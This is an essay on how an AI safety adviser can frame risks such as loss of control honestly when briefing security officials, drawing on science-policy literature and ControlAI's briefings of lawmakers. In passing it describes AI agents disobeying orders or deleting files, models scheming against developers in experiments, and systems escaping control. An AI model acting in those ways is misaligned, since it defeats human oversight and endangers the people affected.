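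A government institute that tests AI systems comes closest to being an arbiter, because its staff run tests to answer ministers' questions. It also has the arbiter's weakness. If a minister asks only whether a model would help terrorists, the staff can answer correctly without mentioning loss of control. A good official would point out the missing question. To set out policies as well, she would need her employer's permission and probably colleagues who understand law and economics.

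Tran and colleagues applied Pielke's roles to 2,664 written comments that US agencies received on AI policy. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations supplied more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than other organisations did, but found no reliable difference between types of organisation. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, 13 of which were civil society organisations. The figures show who brings evidence to regulators, but they can't separate brokers from advocates, because advocates can also cite heavily and the data don't record which policies a comment supports.

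### Can facts and values come apart?

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005) were early critics of Pielke's model. Their *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"* responded to articles by Pielke and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz. They agreed that the linear model was outdated but thought Pielke was bringing it back, because separating advocacy from inquiry implied that inquiry could supply facts untouched by politics. In their view, ecologists, chemists and economists each see a different environmental problem, and each discipline brings assumptions about what matters.

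Suppose an AI agent deletes files that it had orders to keep. If the AI adviser calls this a malfunction, she suggests that the developer should repair it, whereas calling the agent an insider suggests that the ministry should have watched it. Both descriptions fit the same log file, and both imply a judgment about responsibility.

Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, granted that nobody can separate facts and values cleanly, and asked what anyone should do about it. Most natural scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to study the philosophy of their work. Political disputes usually end when one side becomes strong enough to impose its policy, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to fighting on. Opponents don't settle them by agreeing about the nature of knowledge. Sarewitz and Pielke wanted experts to help find options that both sides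 would prefer to continuing the dispute.

That is a good practical answer, because an adviser doesn't need value-free facts to mention a policy the official hadn't thought of. But she shouldn't call her list neutral. Jasanoff usefully proposes that advisers also be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose how uncertain they are and where their information runs out. On AI, the official needs this at least as much as he needs a list of policies. If he receives six policies and one forecast, he won't know that some experts think loss of control is improbable.

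### A unicorn in Washington

Others doubt that honest brokers exist. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Bruce Smith called the honest broker "a unicorn" because everyone in Washington has interests and values. He thought policymakers already assume this and are untroubled by it.

Pielke concedes much of this. He says a single person can rarely act as an arbiter or a broker in a heated dispute, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He would give both jobs to committees with a range of views and good connections to policymakers. Smith replies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is such a committee, and Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy.

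AI has no obvious equivalent of that panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, take on part of the work. It anticipates that many attendees will object that a scientific conference has no business in policy, and answers that researchers already form a consensus at NeurIPS through peer review. Such a body could be a good arbiter of what current systems do, but it would have the wrong membership for a broker, because computer scientists and statisticians are not experts on what a security ministry can do.

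Smith's best evidence is a story from a 2003 conference, where he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would turn to first for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist. They said a lobbyist replies promptly, presents both sides fairly and has to be accurate, because a lobbyist caught misleading people is ruined.

Two people's answers don't prove much, but they suggest that an open advocate can be a good source. But the discipline they describe depends on somebody noticing mistakes. A staff director will soon find out if a lobbyist misstated the cost of a satellite. If an adviser overstates the chance that a future AI system will escape control, the official may not find out for years, if ever. So the adviser has to provide some of the check herself, for instance by naming a well-informed person who disagrees with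 her.

### Who writes the menu?

Widening the official's options is also a choice, and not always a wise one. Jasanoff's example is the British commission under Mary Warnock that reported on embryo research in 1984. It set a limit of 14 days, with regulated experiments allowed before then and none after. She argues that by narrowing the options, the experts gave the public a compromise most people could accept. Pielke criticised climate scientists who rallied behind the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Jasanoff defends them because supporting the treaty could be a way to keep countries negotiating.

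Pielke often compares an honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. But the website has to list some flight first. An adviser who lists twenty AI policies and puts a ban last makes a ban less likely, and if she leaves it out as unrealistic, she has decided what counts as realistic. Pielke's definition partly answers this, since it allows a broker to clarify the options instead of adding to them. He also accepts that nobody needs a broker when competing advocates already cover the range of options. They may do so on stem cells, but a security official may meet only one AI adviser all month.

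Adler blames the law as well as the experts. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, it must regulate as the act prescribes, whether or not that makes sense. In the 1970s the agency had to write rules for lead from smelters although everyone knew that cars were the greater threat. When a finding triggers a rule automatically, he argues, people who want or fear the rule will fight over the finding. Security officials work under similar constraints. If an official has authority over insider threats but not over AI in general, an adviser has a reason to describe an AI problem as an insider threat even when it fits the description badly.

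In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Taylor Dotson (2022) suggests another role, based on an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. The analyst admits to serving some interests over others but, unlike Pielke's advocate, tries to help opposing groups solve a problem together. Dotson's model is an institute in Massachusetts that helps companies replace toxic chemicals. Its scientists look for safer substitutes that companies can afford, without waiting for everyone to agree on how dangerous a chemical is. Companies that might have fought regulation come to support the substitutes.

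The AI adviser could work this way without hiding anything. She fears loss of control and the official fears spies, but both have reason to want narrow permissions and a reliable way to shut an agent off. She can tell him that they want the same measures for different reasons. She also has to tell him that she thinks these measures solve only a small part of the problem, because otherwise he may adopt them and assume the problem is solved.

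## Letting the listener trace a claim back

An adviser can admit that she wants a licensing law and still leave the official unsure what danger the law would reduce. In *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, McKaughan and Elliott (2013) proposed a standard that depends on what the listener can work out for himself. They say ethicists expect scientists to stick to the facts, so that people can make up their own minds, but sometimes also expect them to frame their work for the public good. Their solution is to use helpful frames while enabling the listener to "backtrack", which means tracing the framed claim to relatively uncontroversial facts and seeing how the frame relates to his own values.

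Elliott had earlier defended the same ideal, arguing that scientists have a duty to promote the self-determination of the people they inform. On that view, if an official can't trace the words "insider threat" back to the original claim, the adviser has made part of the official's decision for him.

### The monogamy gene

McKaughan and Elliott's case is research on voles, a group of small rodents. Prairie voles come about as close to monogamy as mammals do, while meadow voles show little interest in each other after mating. The neuroscientist Larry Young and his colleagues linked the difference to a brain receptor for the hormone vasopressin. In 1999 they reported that mice with the prairie vole's version of the receptor became more sociable in response to vasopressin. Later they used gene therapy on meadow voles, which then spent more time huddling near their original companions.

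A reader should be able to get back to roughly those facts. Newspapers instead announced a "monogamy gene", which leaves out the rest of the biology. *A simple story gets complicated* (2006), a biologist's blog post, points out that oxytocin and dopamine also affect social learning and that other species have come to prefer monogamy by other routes. It cites a paper titled "Mammalian monogamy is not controlled by a single gene".

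Journalists had some basis for the single-gene frame. Young himself told Scientific American that changing the activity of one gene could profoundly change a basic social behaviour, but he said this was "in a comparatively simple animal model". The headlines repeated his claim without that qualification.

Other frames left out different details. Discover's *Rakish rodent reformed* reported that researchers could turn promiscuous males into "faithful cuddlers", although the evidence for the voles' faithfulness was that they huddled. Young also suggested that the work might help people with autism, and Scientific American did say that this hope depends on a long step from voles to humans. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and others drew lessons about morality and what it is to be a person. In *Voles, vasopressin, and infidelity*, McKaughan (2012) thought they expected more from neuroscience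 than it could yet provide.

Hasse Walum and colleagues studied 552 people and found that men with one variant of the vasopressin receptor gene were less likely to be married, and that the married ones were more likely to report marital problems. According to University of Minnesota Libraries' *Wrapping Up*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, the researchers warned that the variant can't predict how any individual will behave. National Geographic's *Of voles and men* collected the headlines that followed, including "divorce gene" and "love rat gene". Nobody could tell from "divorce gene" that the study had found a modest average difference, or that many men with the variant are happily married.

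Even readers who notice the exaggeration may not work out the actual finding. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic misnomers* warned that talk of a monogamy gene leads some people to dismiss all genetic influence on behaviour as nonsense. An official who finds the "AI traitor" story silly might likewise dismiss the test results behind it.

The evidence behind a claim can also change. For decades, researchers had found that blocking the oxytocin receptor in adult prairie voles prevented them from bonding. Then The Scientist's *Monogamous Rodents Don't Need "Love Molecule" To Pair Up* reported that voles without the receptor pair up anyway. A listener who had learned what happened when scientists blocked the receptor still knew something true, while one who had learned that oxytocin is the love molecule had to start again.

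### Four repairs

To help people backtrack, McKaughan and Elliott recommend that communicators identify a frame's weaknesses, prevent misunderstandings of it, separate well-supported findings from speculation, and acknowledge the main alternative frames. A journalist attached to the single-gene story could have said that other hormones matter and that no genetic test will identify a good husband. She could also have separated the findings about huddling from the hopes about autism, and mentioned that culture affects fidelity too.

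The AI adviser can do the same for opening A, which compares a disobedient agent to a compromised insider:

> An AI agent on your networks may act against orders, as a compromised insider would, even if nobody has hacked it. The comparison doesn't hold for scale, because an agent can run as thousands of copies. Developers have already seen agents break rules in tests. My own forecast is that a far more capable system could escape control and kill a great many people, but some good researchers think I'm wrong. Others would tell you to worry first about terrorists using these systems.

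The adviser can say this in less than a minute. The official still gets a comparison he can use, but he also learns where it stops applying and which part is the adviser's own opinion.

There is some evidence that her last sentence helps, even though it advertises somebody else's worry. In *Moving beyond narrow definitions of gene drive*, researchers showed American and British teachers several frames for gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. The teachers questioned the frames, used one to argue against another, and often read a frame differently from how its inventors had intended. Teachers discuss ideas for a living, so a tired official hearing two frames in a briefing might do less with them, but if he hears only one, he has nothing to compare it with.

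### Where tracing back fails

Tracing a claim back works best when it leads to an experiment. A reader who doubts the "monogamy gene" can trace it to an observation of a vole huddling in a cage. An official who doubts that AI could kill a large share of humanity can trace that claim to some tests of present systems, but it also relies on a forecast that experts dispute. The adviser can't support the forecast with an uncontroversial fact, but she can describe the disagreement and say which side she is on.

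Elliott admits other limits in *A Tapestry of Values*, his 2018 response to critics. He agrees with the philosopher Heather Douglas that scientists can never be perfectly transparent about their value judgments, because there are too many and scientists probably don't notice many of their own. Listeners also can't always work out what they would have concluded with different values. Elliott borrows Andrew Schroeder's distinction between "fixed" values, which the listener can't undo, and "user-assessable" ones, which the listener can replace with his own. If the adviser says only that loss of control should be the ministry's top priority, her values are fixed into the ranking. If she says how likely she thinks it is and separately how bad it would be, the official can disagree about the badness and rank the dangers again.

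Disclosure may not be enough to fix some frames. SciCommBites' *The frame game* summarises a 2024 article by Elliott and three environmental health researchers on chemicals that disturb human hormones. Scientists had described the effect of the herbicide atrazine on frogs as "chemical castration". The phrase spread widely, the media turned it into a story about threatened masculinity, and some groups added misogynistic and homophobic remarks. Elliott and his colleagues think communicators should avoid such terms, since disclosing the problem doesn't solve it. Opening C's claim that a rival "will dominate us" could turn out the same way, because the official may repeat the phrase to his minister and forget every qualification that came with it.

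### Five principles and the missing ice

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* describes three processes that matter for such projections: the ocean expands as it warms, mountain glaciers melt, and ice sheets disintegrate. Scientists couldn't yet model how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might slide into the sea, so the range left out any rapid change in their flow, as the panel stated. But a harbour authority that took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have built its wall too low for the rise scientists feared most.

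In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) concluded that the incomplete figures could have led some audiences to underestimate the risk. They wanted scientists to base such choices on principles instead of deciding case by case, and proposed five: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They considered some of these important in themselves and others only as means to an end, so scientists may trade them off against one another.

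Honesty has to be in the protected group, because a scientist who may trade it away has no principle left to constrain her. Precision seems easiest to trade. "Somewhere between a few percent and a third" is less precise than "8 percent", but it is the better answer if that is all she knows. She may also have to give up some relevance. The official might prefer to hear only about his own network, but she can honestly spend a minute on something larger, even if it bores him.

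The other two are harder to give up. Without a statement of uncertainty, the official can't tell a hunch from a measurement. Transparency about the process doesn't require a long explanation of methods, but the official should know whether a number came from tests, a survey of researchers or the adviser's own judgment.

The sea-level range is an uncomfortable precedent for AI advice. The panel put numbers on the processes it could model and left out much of the process that could do the most damage. An adviser does something similar if she describes AI-assisted cyberattacks in detail because there are cases to count, but omits loss of control because nobody can quantify it. Because she is precise about the smaller danger, the official may think she has covered the whole subject.

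A caveat also has to stay in the advice when someone passes it on. Kopp and colleagues, in *Communicating uncertainty and ambiguity*, examined how successive IPCC reports presented sea-level uncertainty and how regional assessments interpreted them. In Rutgers University's *Assessment of How Climate Scientists Communicate Risk Shows Imperfections, Improvements*, Kopp says that ambiguity in the projections can affect planners' decisions. The same article suggests judging the panel's 2021 report partly by whether later regional assessments reflect it accurately. The official whom the AI adviser briefs is in the position of a regional assessor. He will probably write a page for someone senior, and if he leaves out loss of control, that reader won't learn about it from the briefing.

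### What readers conclude

A listener may not bother to trace a claim back, so making it traceable isn't enough. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested this in medicine in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They defined spin as reporting that aims to convince readers a treatment works better than the results show. They took published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions contained spin, and rewrote them without it. Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract in one version or the other.

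Readers of the spun versions rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The result is striking because the readers included people who had run trials, written them up or reviewed them, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. An abstract normally gives its results just before its conclusion, so many of these readers could probably have traced the conclusion back to the results a few lines above.

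They also rated the spun trials as less rigorous. These are averages, so the people who doubted a trial may not have been the ones who liked its treatment. Still, the group's doubts about the trials' quality didn't keep it from being swayed by their conclusions.

The effect looks larger among laypeople. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, gave patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies and asked how beneficial they thought each treatment would be. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for laboratory and animal studies, 7.6 and 5.8 for early human trials without randomisation, and 7.2 and 4.9 for later randomised trials. News stories differ too much from the abstracts the clinicians read for a strict comparison, but an official who is new to AI is more like the patients than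 the clinicians.

These experiments measure what readers believe afterwards, without having to establish what the writer intended. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, say that spin can be unintentional. Their definition is wider than the one here, because it could include a writer who has misread her own results and believes every word she writes. However, *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of 35 reports, found only two that had looked at how spin affects readers' interpretation, and only one of those had considered actual decisions.

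Listeners can also reach a wrong conclusion that nobody intended. In October 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, organisers asked participants how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said about 10 percent, while the technology experts gave higher figures. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, Baruch Fischhoff (2012) thinks the technology experts had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10 percent chance was reason enough to worry, because participants expected the virus to kill 15 percent of the people it infected.

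An official who watches a frightened AI adviser could make the same mistake, or the opposite one if she stays calm for his sake. She can prevent both by giving him her probability estimate and saying what it refers to. Fischhoff notes that people understand "70 percent" in a rain forecast but aren't sure whether it refers to the time, the area or the chance of any rain at all. "A 10 percent chance of losing control" is just as unclear until she says which systems she means and by what year.

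### Four questions about a recasting

Taken together, these cases suggest four questions an adviser can ask before a meeting:

1. Is the recast claim true on its own?
2. Does it keep the cause, the scale and the uncertainty of the original?
3. Can the listener get back to the original?
4. Would the missing part change his decision?

An adviser shouldn't make a recast claim she believes is false. A claim she believes to be true still misleads the listener if it leaves out some of the risk's cause, scale or uncertainty, and he can't recover what is missing but would decide differently if he could. If she knows this and makes the claim anyway, she is spinning.

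Making the information available also isn't enough to ensure that the listener can recover the original claim. Boutron's clinicians probably had the results in front of them. An appendix or a link at the bottom of a slide isn't enough for an official who has never heard of loss of control.

### Racing or pacing

The question about the decision is easiest to see with numbers, which are all invented here. Suppose a government can race to build stronger AI or pace itself. Loss of control would do 100 units of harm, and domination by a rival would do 20. Racing carries a 10 percent chance of each. Pacing cuts the chance of losing control to 5 percent but raises the chance of a rival's dominance to 20 percent. The expected harm of each option is the sum of each probability multiplied by its harm.

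| | Loss of control (harm 100) | Rival dominance (harm 20) | Expected harm | Expected harm if the adviser omits loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | 10% | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 |
| Pacing | 5% | 20% | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 |

An official who hears about both dangers should choose pacing. If he hears only about the rival, he compares 2 with 4 and chooses racing. The adviser may have told him nothing false, but he picks the option she believes will do a third more harm.

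Whether the omission reverses his choice depends on how much that choice changes the danger, not on how large the danger is. If loss of control were 10 percent likely either way, the totals would be 12 for racing and 14 for pacing, and he would race whether or not he had heard of it. But racing saves only 2 units of harm from the rival, so leaving out loss of control leads him to the wrong choice whenever racing makes it more than two percentage points more likely than pacing does. Even if the danger were equal under both options, he would need to know about it if he had a third one, such as not building the system at all.

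AI safety advisers can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the official considers domination by a rival much worse than they do, and gives it 60 units instead of 20. Racing then comes to 16 and pacing to 17, so he should narrowly prefer racing by his own values. If an adviser tells him only about loss of control, he compares 10 for racing with 5 for pacing and chooses to pace. She has replaced his values with hers, just as the man who talked only about the rival replaced them with his. The two options come out equal if he gives domination by the rival 50 units, half the harm of losing control, but he can work that out only if she gives him her probabilities separately from her view of how bad each outcome would be.

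Nobody has figures like these for real AI policy, and some people would refuse to average a small chance of extinction with anything else. The adviser can still use the method roughly. She should mention the omitted danger if it would change the choice under even one estimate she finds plausible.

### The three openings

Opening A is true on its own, but it mainly leaves out the scale of the danger. The official might work out that a more capable agent could do more damage, but he would have no reason to infer mass death from a ruined network. Whether that matters depends on what he is deciding. If he only has to choose which files an agent on his network may open, he should restrict it either way, and A will serve him well. If he is advising a minister on whether companies should build much more capable systems, the scale could change his answer, so the adviser should give him the longer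 version.

B, the warning about hostile groups, is also true on its own, but the official can't reason from it to loss of control. An official who decides which laboratories may order dangerous DNA can still act on B without hearing the adviser's main fear, because DNA controls would make just as much sense to him if he had heard it. The same briefing would mislead an official who is choosing between a closely guarded government AI system and no system, because he would conclude that good guards solve the problem.

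C fails the first question for this adviser, but she could say something close to it that she does believe: "If a rival learns to control much stronger AI before we do, that rival may dominate us. I doubt that anyone will learn in time." The first sentence states the official's worry in a form she can accept, and the second lets him trace the claim back to her own worry about losing control. A colleague who expects control to hold could leave out the second sentence, but he would still have to mention the risk of losing control if he thinks racing adds even a few percentage points to it, because the official's choice may depend on that.

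### No briefing can include everything

The four questions don't require an adviser with half an hour to attach a history of the evidence to every sentence. Fischhoff argues that decision-makers need the facts and uncertainties that bear on their decisions, and that other knowledge is nice to have. They don't need coursework in ecology to understand that scientists have little experience with the effects of ocean acidification. Similarly, the official needs to know that an AI system might disobey, how bad that could get, and how sure anyone is, but not how engineers train it.

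A better objection is that the adviser often can't tell what bears on the listener's decision. She may not know what he will have to decide next month, and she has a stake in thinking that her main fear always matters. Fischhoff's advice is to have decision-makers describe their decisions in their own terms before the experts raise anything else. She will learn more from five minutes of listening than from guessing. If she still can't tell whether a danger is relevant, mentioning it takes only a few seconds, and leaving it out could lead him to make the wrong choice.

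Some experts leave things out because they think the listener can't handle them or already knows them. Fischhoff thinks both assumptions are often wrong and that experts should test them. People routinely overestimate how much of what they know is obvious to others, and an adviser who has thought about loss of control for ten years may forget that she hasn't mentioned it. He recommends trying the message on a few non-experts first and asking them to put it in their own words. In a private briefing, the adviser can ask the official himself to do this. If he says his staff should find out which foreign service is behind the agent, she can still tell him that there may not be one.

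## The case for stating the main fear plainly

The adviser could save herself much of this work by stating her main fear first. She has held back because she expects the official to stop listening once she says that AI could kill a large share of humanity. Some people who share her fear think he would keep listening, and that she owes him the truth even if he wouldn't.

The best-known advocates of stating the main fear plainly are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in all areas. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the book's website, Soares replies to people who would rather hear him talk about job losses, AI-assisted bioterrorists or the water that data centres use. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a global ban on superintelligence,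 has acted on much the same argument by briefing hundreds of lawmakers on the risk of extinction.

### Why Soares would say it

Soares thinks that hiding the main fear is dishonest and that people notice. When an adviser argues from a danger she considers secondary, her argument tends to be slightly wrong, for the same reasons that she considers the danger secondary. Suppose she talks about terrorists, and the official proposes locking the best models in a guarded government building. That is a sensible answer to terrorism but doesn't address her main fear, so she will object, and he may then wonder what she is really worried about.

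People may be worse at noticing than Soares thinks. Clinicians in Boutron's trial of cancer abstracts rated the studies with spun abstracts as less rigorous, but still rated their treatments more highly. But if an official is unlikely to notice, the adviser has more reason to be honest, because the official can't protect himself.

Soares also argues that time may be short. When he wrote, the heads of AI companies were saying that AI might outperform human researchers within one to four years, which would leave little time to start officials on familiar problems and work up to superintelligence. Because this argument depends on a forecast, an adviser who doesn't expect dangerous systems until 2050 has time for the slower approach, but she would still have to answer the charge of dishonesty.

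Soares's other two reasons are that officials who hear about a lesser danger will choose remedies for that danger, and that they take the strong claim better than advisers expect. He recalls dinners at which guests who worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about a superintelligence that might wipe everyone out and might be only three years away. Soares says his frank conversations in Washington have often gone well. He doesn't claim to be an expert on politics, and because he has written a book on extinction, the officials he meets are probably more willing than most to discuss it.

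Soares believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he can say it without qualification. An adviser who puts the chance at 10 percent would mislead the official if she said the same thing, so to state her fear plainly she also has to say how likely she thinks it is.

### A remedy for the wrong risk

The argument about remedies is older than the book. In 2023, when few officials had heard of any of this, the forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* described how a successful campaign could fail. In its scenario, advisers persuade a government that AI mustn't help anyone build a bioweapon and that users mustn't be able to trick a model into ignoring its rules. One company spends $2 billion on preventing such tricks, and another helps developers remove dangerous biology from their training data. The companies have done everything the government asked, and they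 keep building more capable systems until one escapes control.

The advisers could go back and ask for a stricter law. But they would have to explain why they had never mentioned this danger, and the officials would think they had already dealt with AI. Some officials would have agreed to delay the economic benefits only until the companies solved the bioweapons problem, and would now learn that they had to keep waiting for an unrelated reason.

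The post also warned that officials who hear only how powerful AI is may decide to get it first. If the adviser tells a defence ministry that AI could break into any network in the world, she should expect the ministry to want that capability. The racing-or-pacing calculation showed the same effect in numbers.

The post's author has since changed some of these views. Commenters objected at the time that even a flawed law might slow the companies down and get governments used to overseeing them. Those are good reasons to support a flawed law, but they don't justify hiding why one wants it. The adviser can back a rule on bioweapons and tell the official that it won't prevent what the adviser fears most. Soares himself accepts that the problems overlap a little and that advocates can build support by pointing this out.

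Advisers can have respectable reasons for not naming the risks they fear. The head of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but didn't name any, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted it to gain them access to officials, and worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

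The joint letter was hard to use, though it probably didn't give anyone a false belief about AI. An official would have had to guess what the organisations wanted him to prevent, and if he guessed from what other people were writing, he would probably have guessed wrong. CeSIA's head reports that among 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, 518 contained the word "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". These counts can't show how many writers were holding back, because most may never have had the fear.

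CeSIA's head still thinks that an adviser needn't always be blunt in a first meeting, for instance if she can win support for a measure that makes sense even to someone who doesn't believe in catastrophe. That fits the test from the previous section of whether the missing part would change the listener's decision. An official who is about to require stronger passwords on his network, for example, doesn't need to hear about the risk of extinction first.

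### Is "national security crisis" enough?

Some people who talk to US policymakers have argued that the choice of words hardly matters. In their view, policymakers react in much the same way to "AI could cause a national security crisis" and "AI could kill everyone", because either would make AI one of their top priorities. People in AI safety care about the difference between a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody, but most policymakers don't.

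This is plausible as a claim about attention, but the official also has to decide what to do. A country can survive a crisis, hold an inquiry and write better rules, so an official who expects a crisis may be willing to learn by trial and error, which is impossible if the disaster kills everyone.

The more common reply is that "national security crisis" doesn't specify the cause. An official who hears it may think of a war with China and plan for that. People who prefer the phrase admit this, and say the adviser must then also explain how an AI system could take over. They add, correctly, that "AI could kill everyone" doesn't explain how this could happen either.

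| What the adviser says | Scale | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could cause a national security crisis." | Serious, but anything from a power cut to a war | Open |
| "AI could kill everyone." | Clear | Open: a terrorist's pathogen would fit |
| "An AI agent on your network may act against orders." | Seems small | Clear |
| "AI systems could escape our control and kill most of us." | Clear | Clear |

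The last sentence takes about four seconds to say, so the adviser can't claim that the half hour was too short to include it. She can include it and still use the language of security, while making clear which kind of crisis she means. She can say that this is a national security problem because AI systems could escape human control and kill most of the people her listener is supposed to protect.

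### Seventy briefings in Britain

Whether officials will listen to such a sentence is a factual question, and ControlAI has more recorded experience with it than almost anyone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

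The lawmakers García Martínez met were much like the official in the example. Between 80 and 85 percent had little experience of AI beyond asking a chatbot for help with a speech or a similar task. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Yet one in three of the lawmakers she met supported a statement that mentioned extinction, though people had told ControlAI before the campaign began that lawmakers never would.

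She raised the risk gently. She expected that if she simply announced that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker would ask "How so?", and she didn't think a policy adviser from a campaign group had the authority to answer convincingly. So she showed him a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and let him read the signatures. She explained the risk once he was wondering why people would fear something they were building.

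The explanation used things he already understood. She told lawmakers that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they grow an AI system from data and can't easily see how it works. She described experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. She also pointed out that a company must show a bridge, drug or aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and asked why AI should be different.

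That last argument is a good example of recasting. A lawmaker who has never thought about superintelligence knows why engineers test bridges. But García Martínez used the comparison to explain her main fear, not to replace it, so nobody left thinking that she was worried about chatbots that give bad advice. She tells other advisers that if they believe humanity faces extinction, they aren't "doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact".

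### What the lawmakers signed

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started, so it is much lower than the result of dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings.

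Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the assessment. Torchbearer is separate from ControlAI, but the two collaborate, and some of ControlAI's staff are among Torchbearer's founders. The authors disclose this and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. ControlAI (2026) also gives a rate of about one in two, but this is ControlAI's own count of the same meetings.

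The rate rose from about a third to about half in a year. García Martínez and her colleagues kept revising their pitch and may have improved it. Lawmakers may also have found it easier to sign once they could see a hundred colleagues on the list.

They signed a short statement, which says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. The signatories praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and public services, then say that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They end by asking the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems.

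The best-known trial of plain speaking put extinction and national security in one statement, and nobody can tell which of them persuaded lawmakers to sign. The sentence on extinction only reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker could sign it while thinking that the Nobel laureates were exaggerating. The sentence on security is a direct claim, but it doesn't explain how superintelligence would compromise security. One signatory may have imagined a system that escapes from its developers, and another a hostile state with a better system than Britain's.

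ControlAI also relies on the security language elsewhere. When it started meeting lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States, it told them that dozens of British lawmakers recognised the extinction risk from AI and saw superintelligence as a national security threat. On a page about its American work, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff on both extinction risk and national security, but it doesn't report what share of these briefings led to support.

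Some of the campaign's supporters later described the danger more clearly. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI, the amendment defines superintelligence to cover systems that can endanger a country's security on their own, "escape human oversight" and destabilise relations between states. A minister who reads that definition will understand that the system itself is the threat. Lgonza and a co-author report that 11 MPs co-sponsored the amendment and that the House of Commons hadn't yet considered it when they wrote.

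### How much a signature proves

Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan, claims in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive once they are told about the danger. He thinks the 112 signatures ControlAI had by then settle the argument. He accuses think tanks of inventing sophisticated reasons to avoid the subject.

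A commenter on his post was unimpressed, counting only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112. The commenter picked five of them at random and looked up what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The commenter suspected that a fair number of MPs simply dislike AI and will sign things that criticise it.

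Alfour replied that he had only set out to show that experts were wrong when they said politicians couldn't hear about extinction. He has a good case on that narrower point, and the 112 names should give some reassurance to an adviser who expects ridicule. But the names are not enough to support his claim that persuasion is easy. A lawmaker who believed that AI might kill everyone would presumably bring it up again, and most in the commenter's small sample hadn't.

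The figures also don't show that stating the main fear works better than recasting it. ControlAI didn't brief a second group of lawmakers on bioterrorism alone and compare the results. The lawmakers also selected themselves by agreeing to spend 45 minutes with a group that campaigns on AI risk, and at first García Martínez looked for those interested in the subject. About half of the politicians didn't sign. Some may avoid signing anything, but others may have stopped listening, as the adviser fears, without saying so. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor she has wasted their time.

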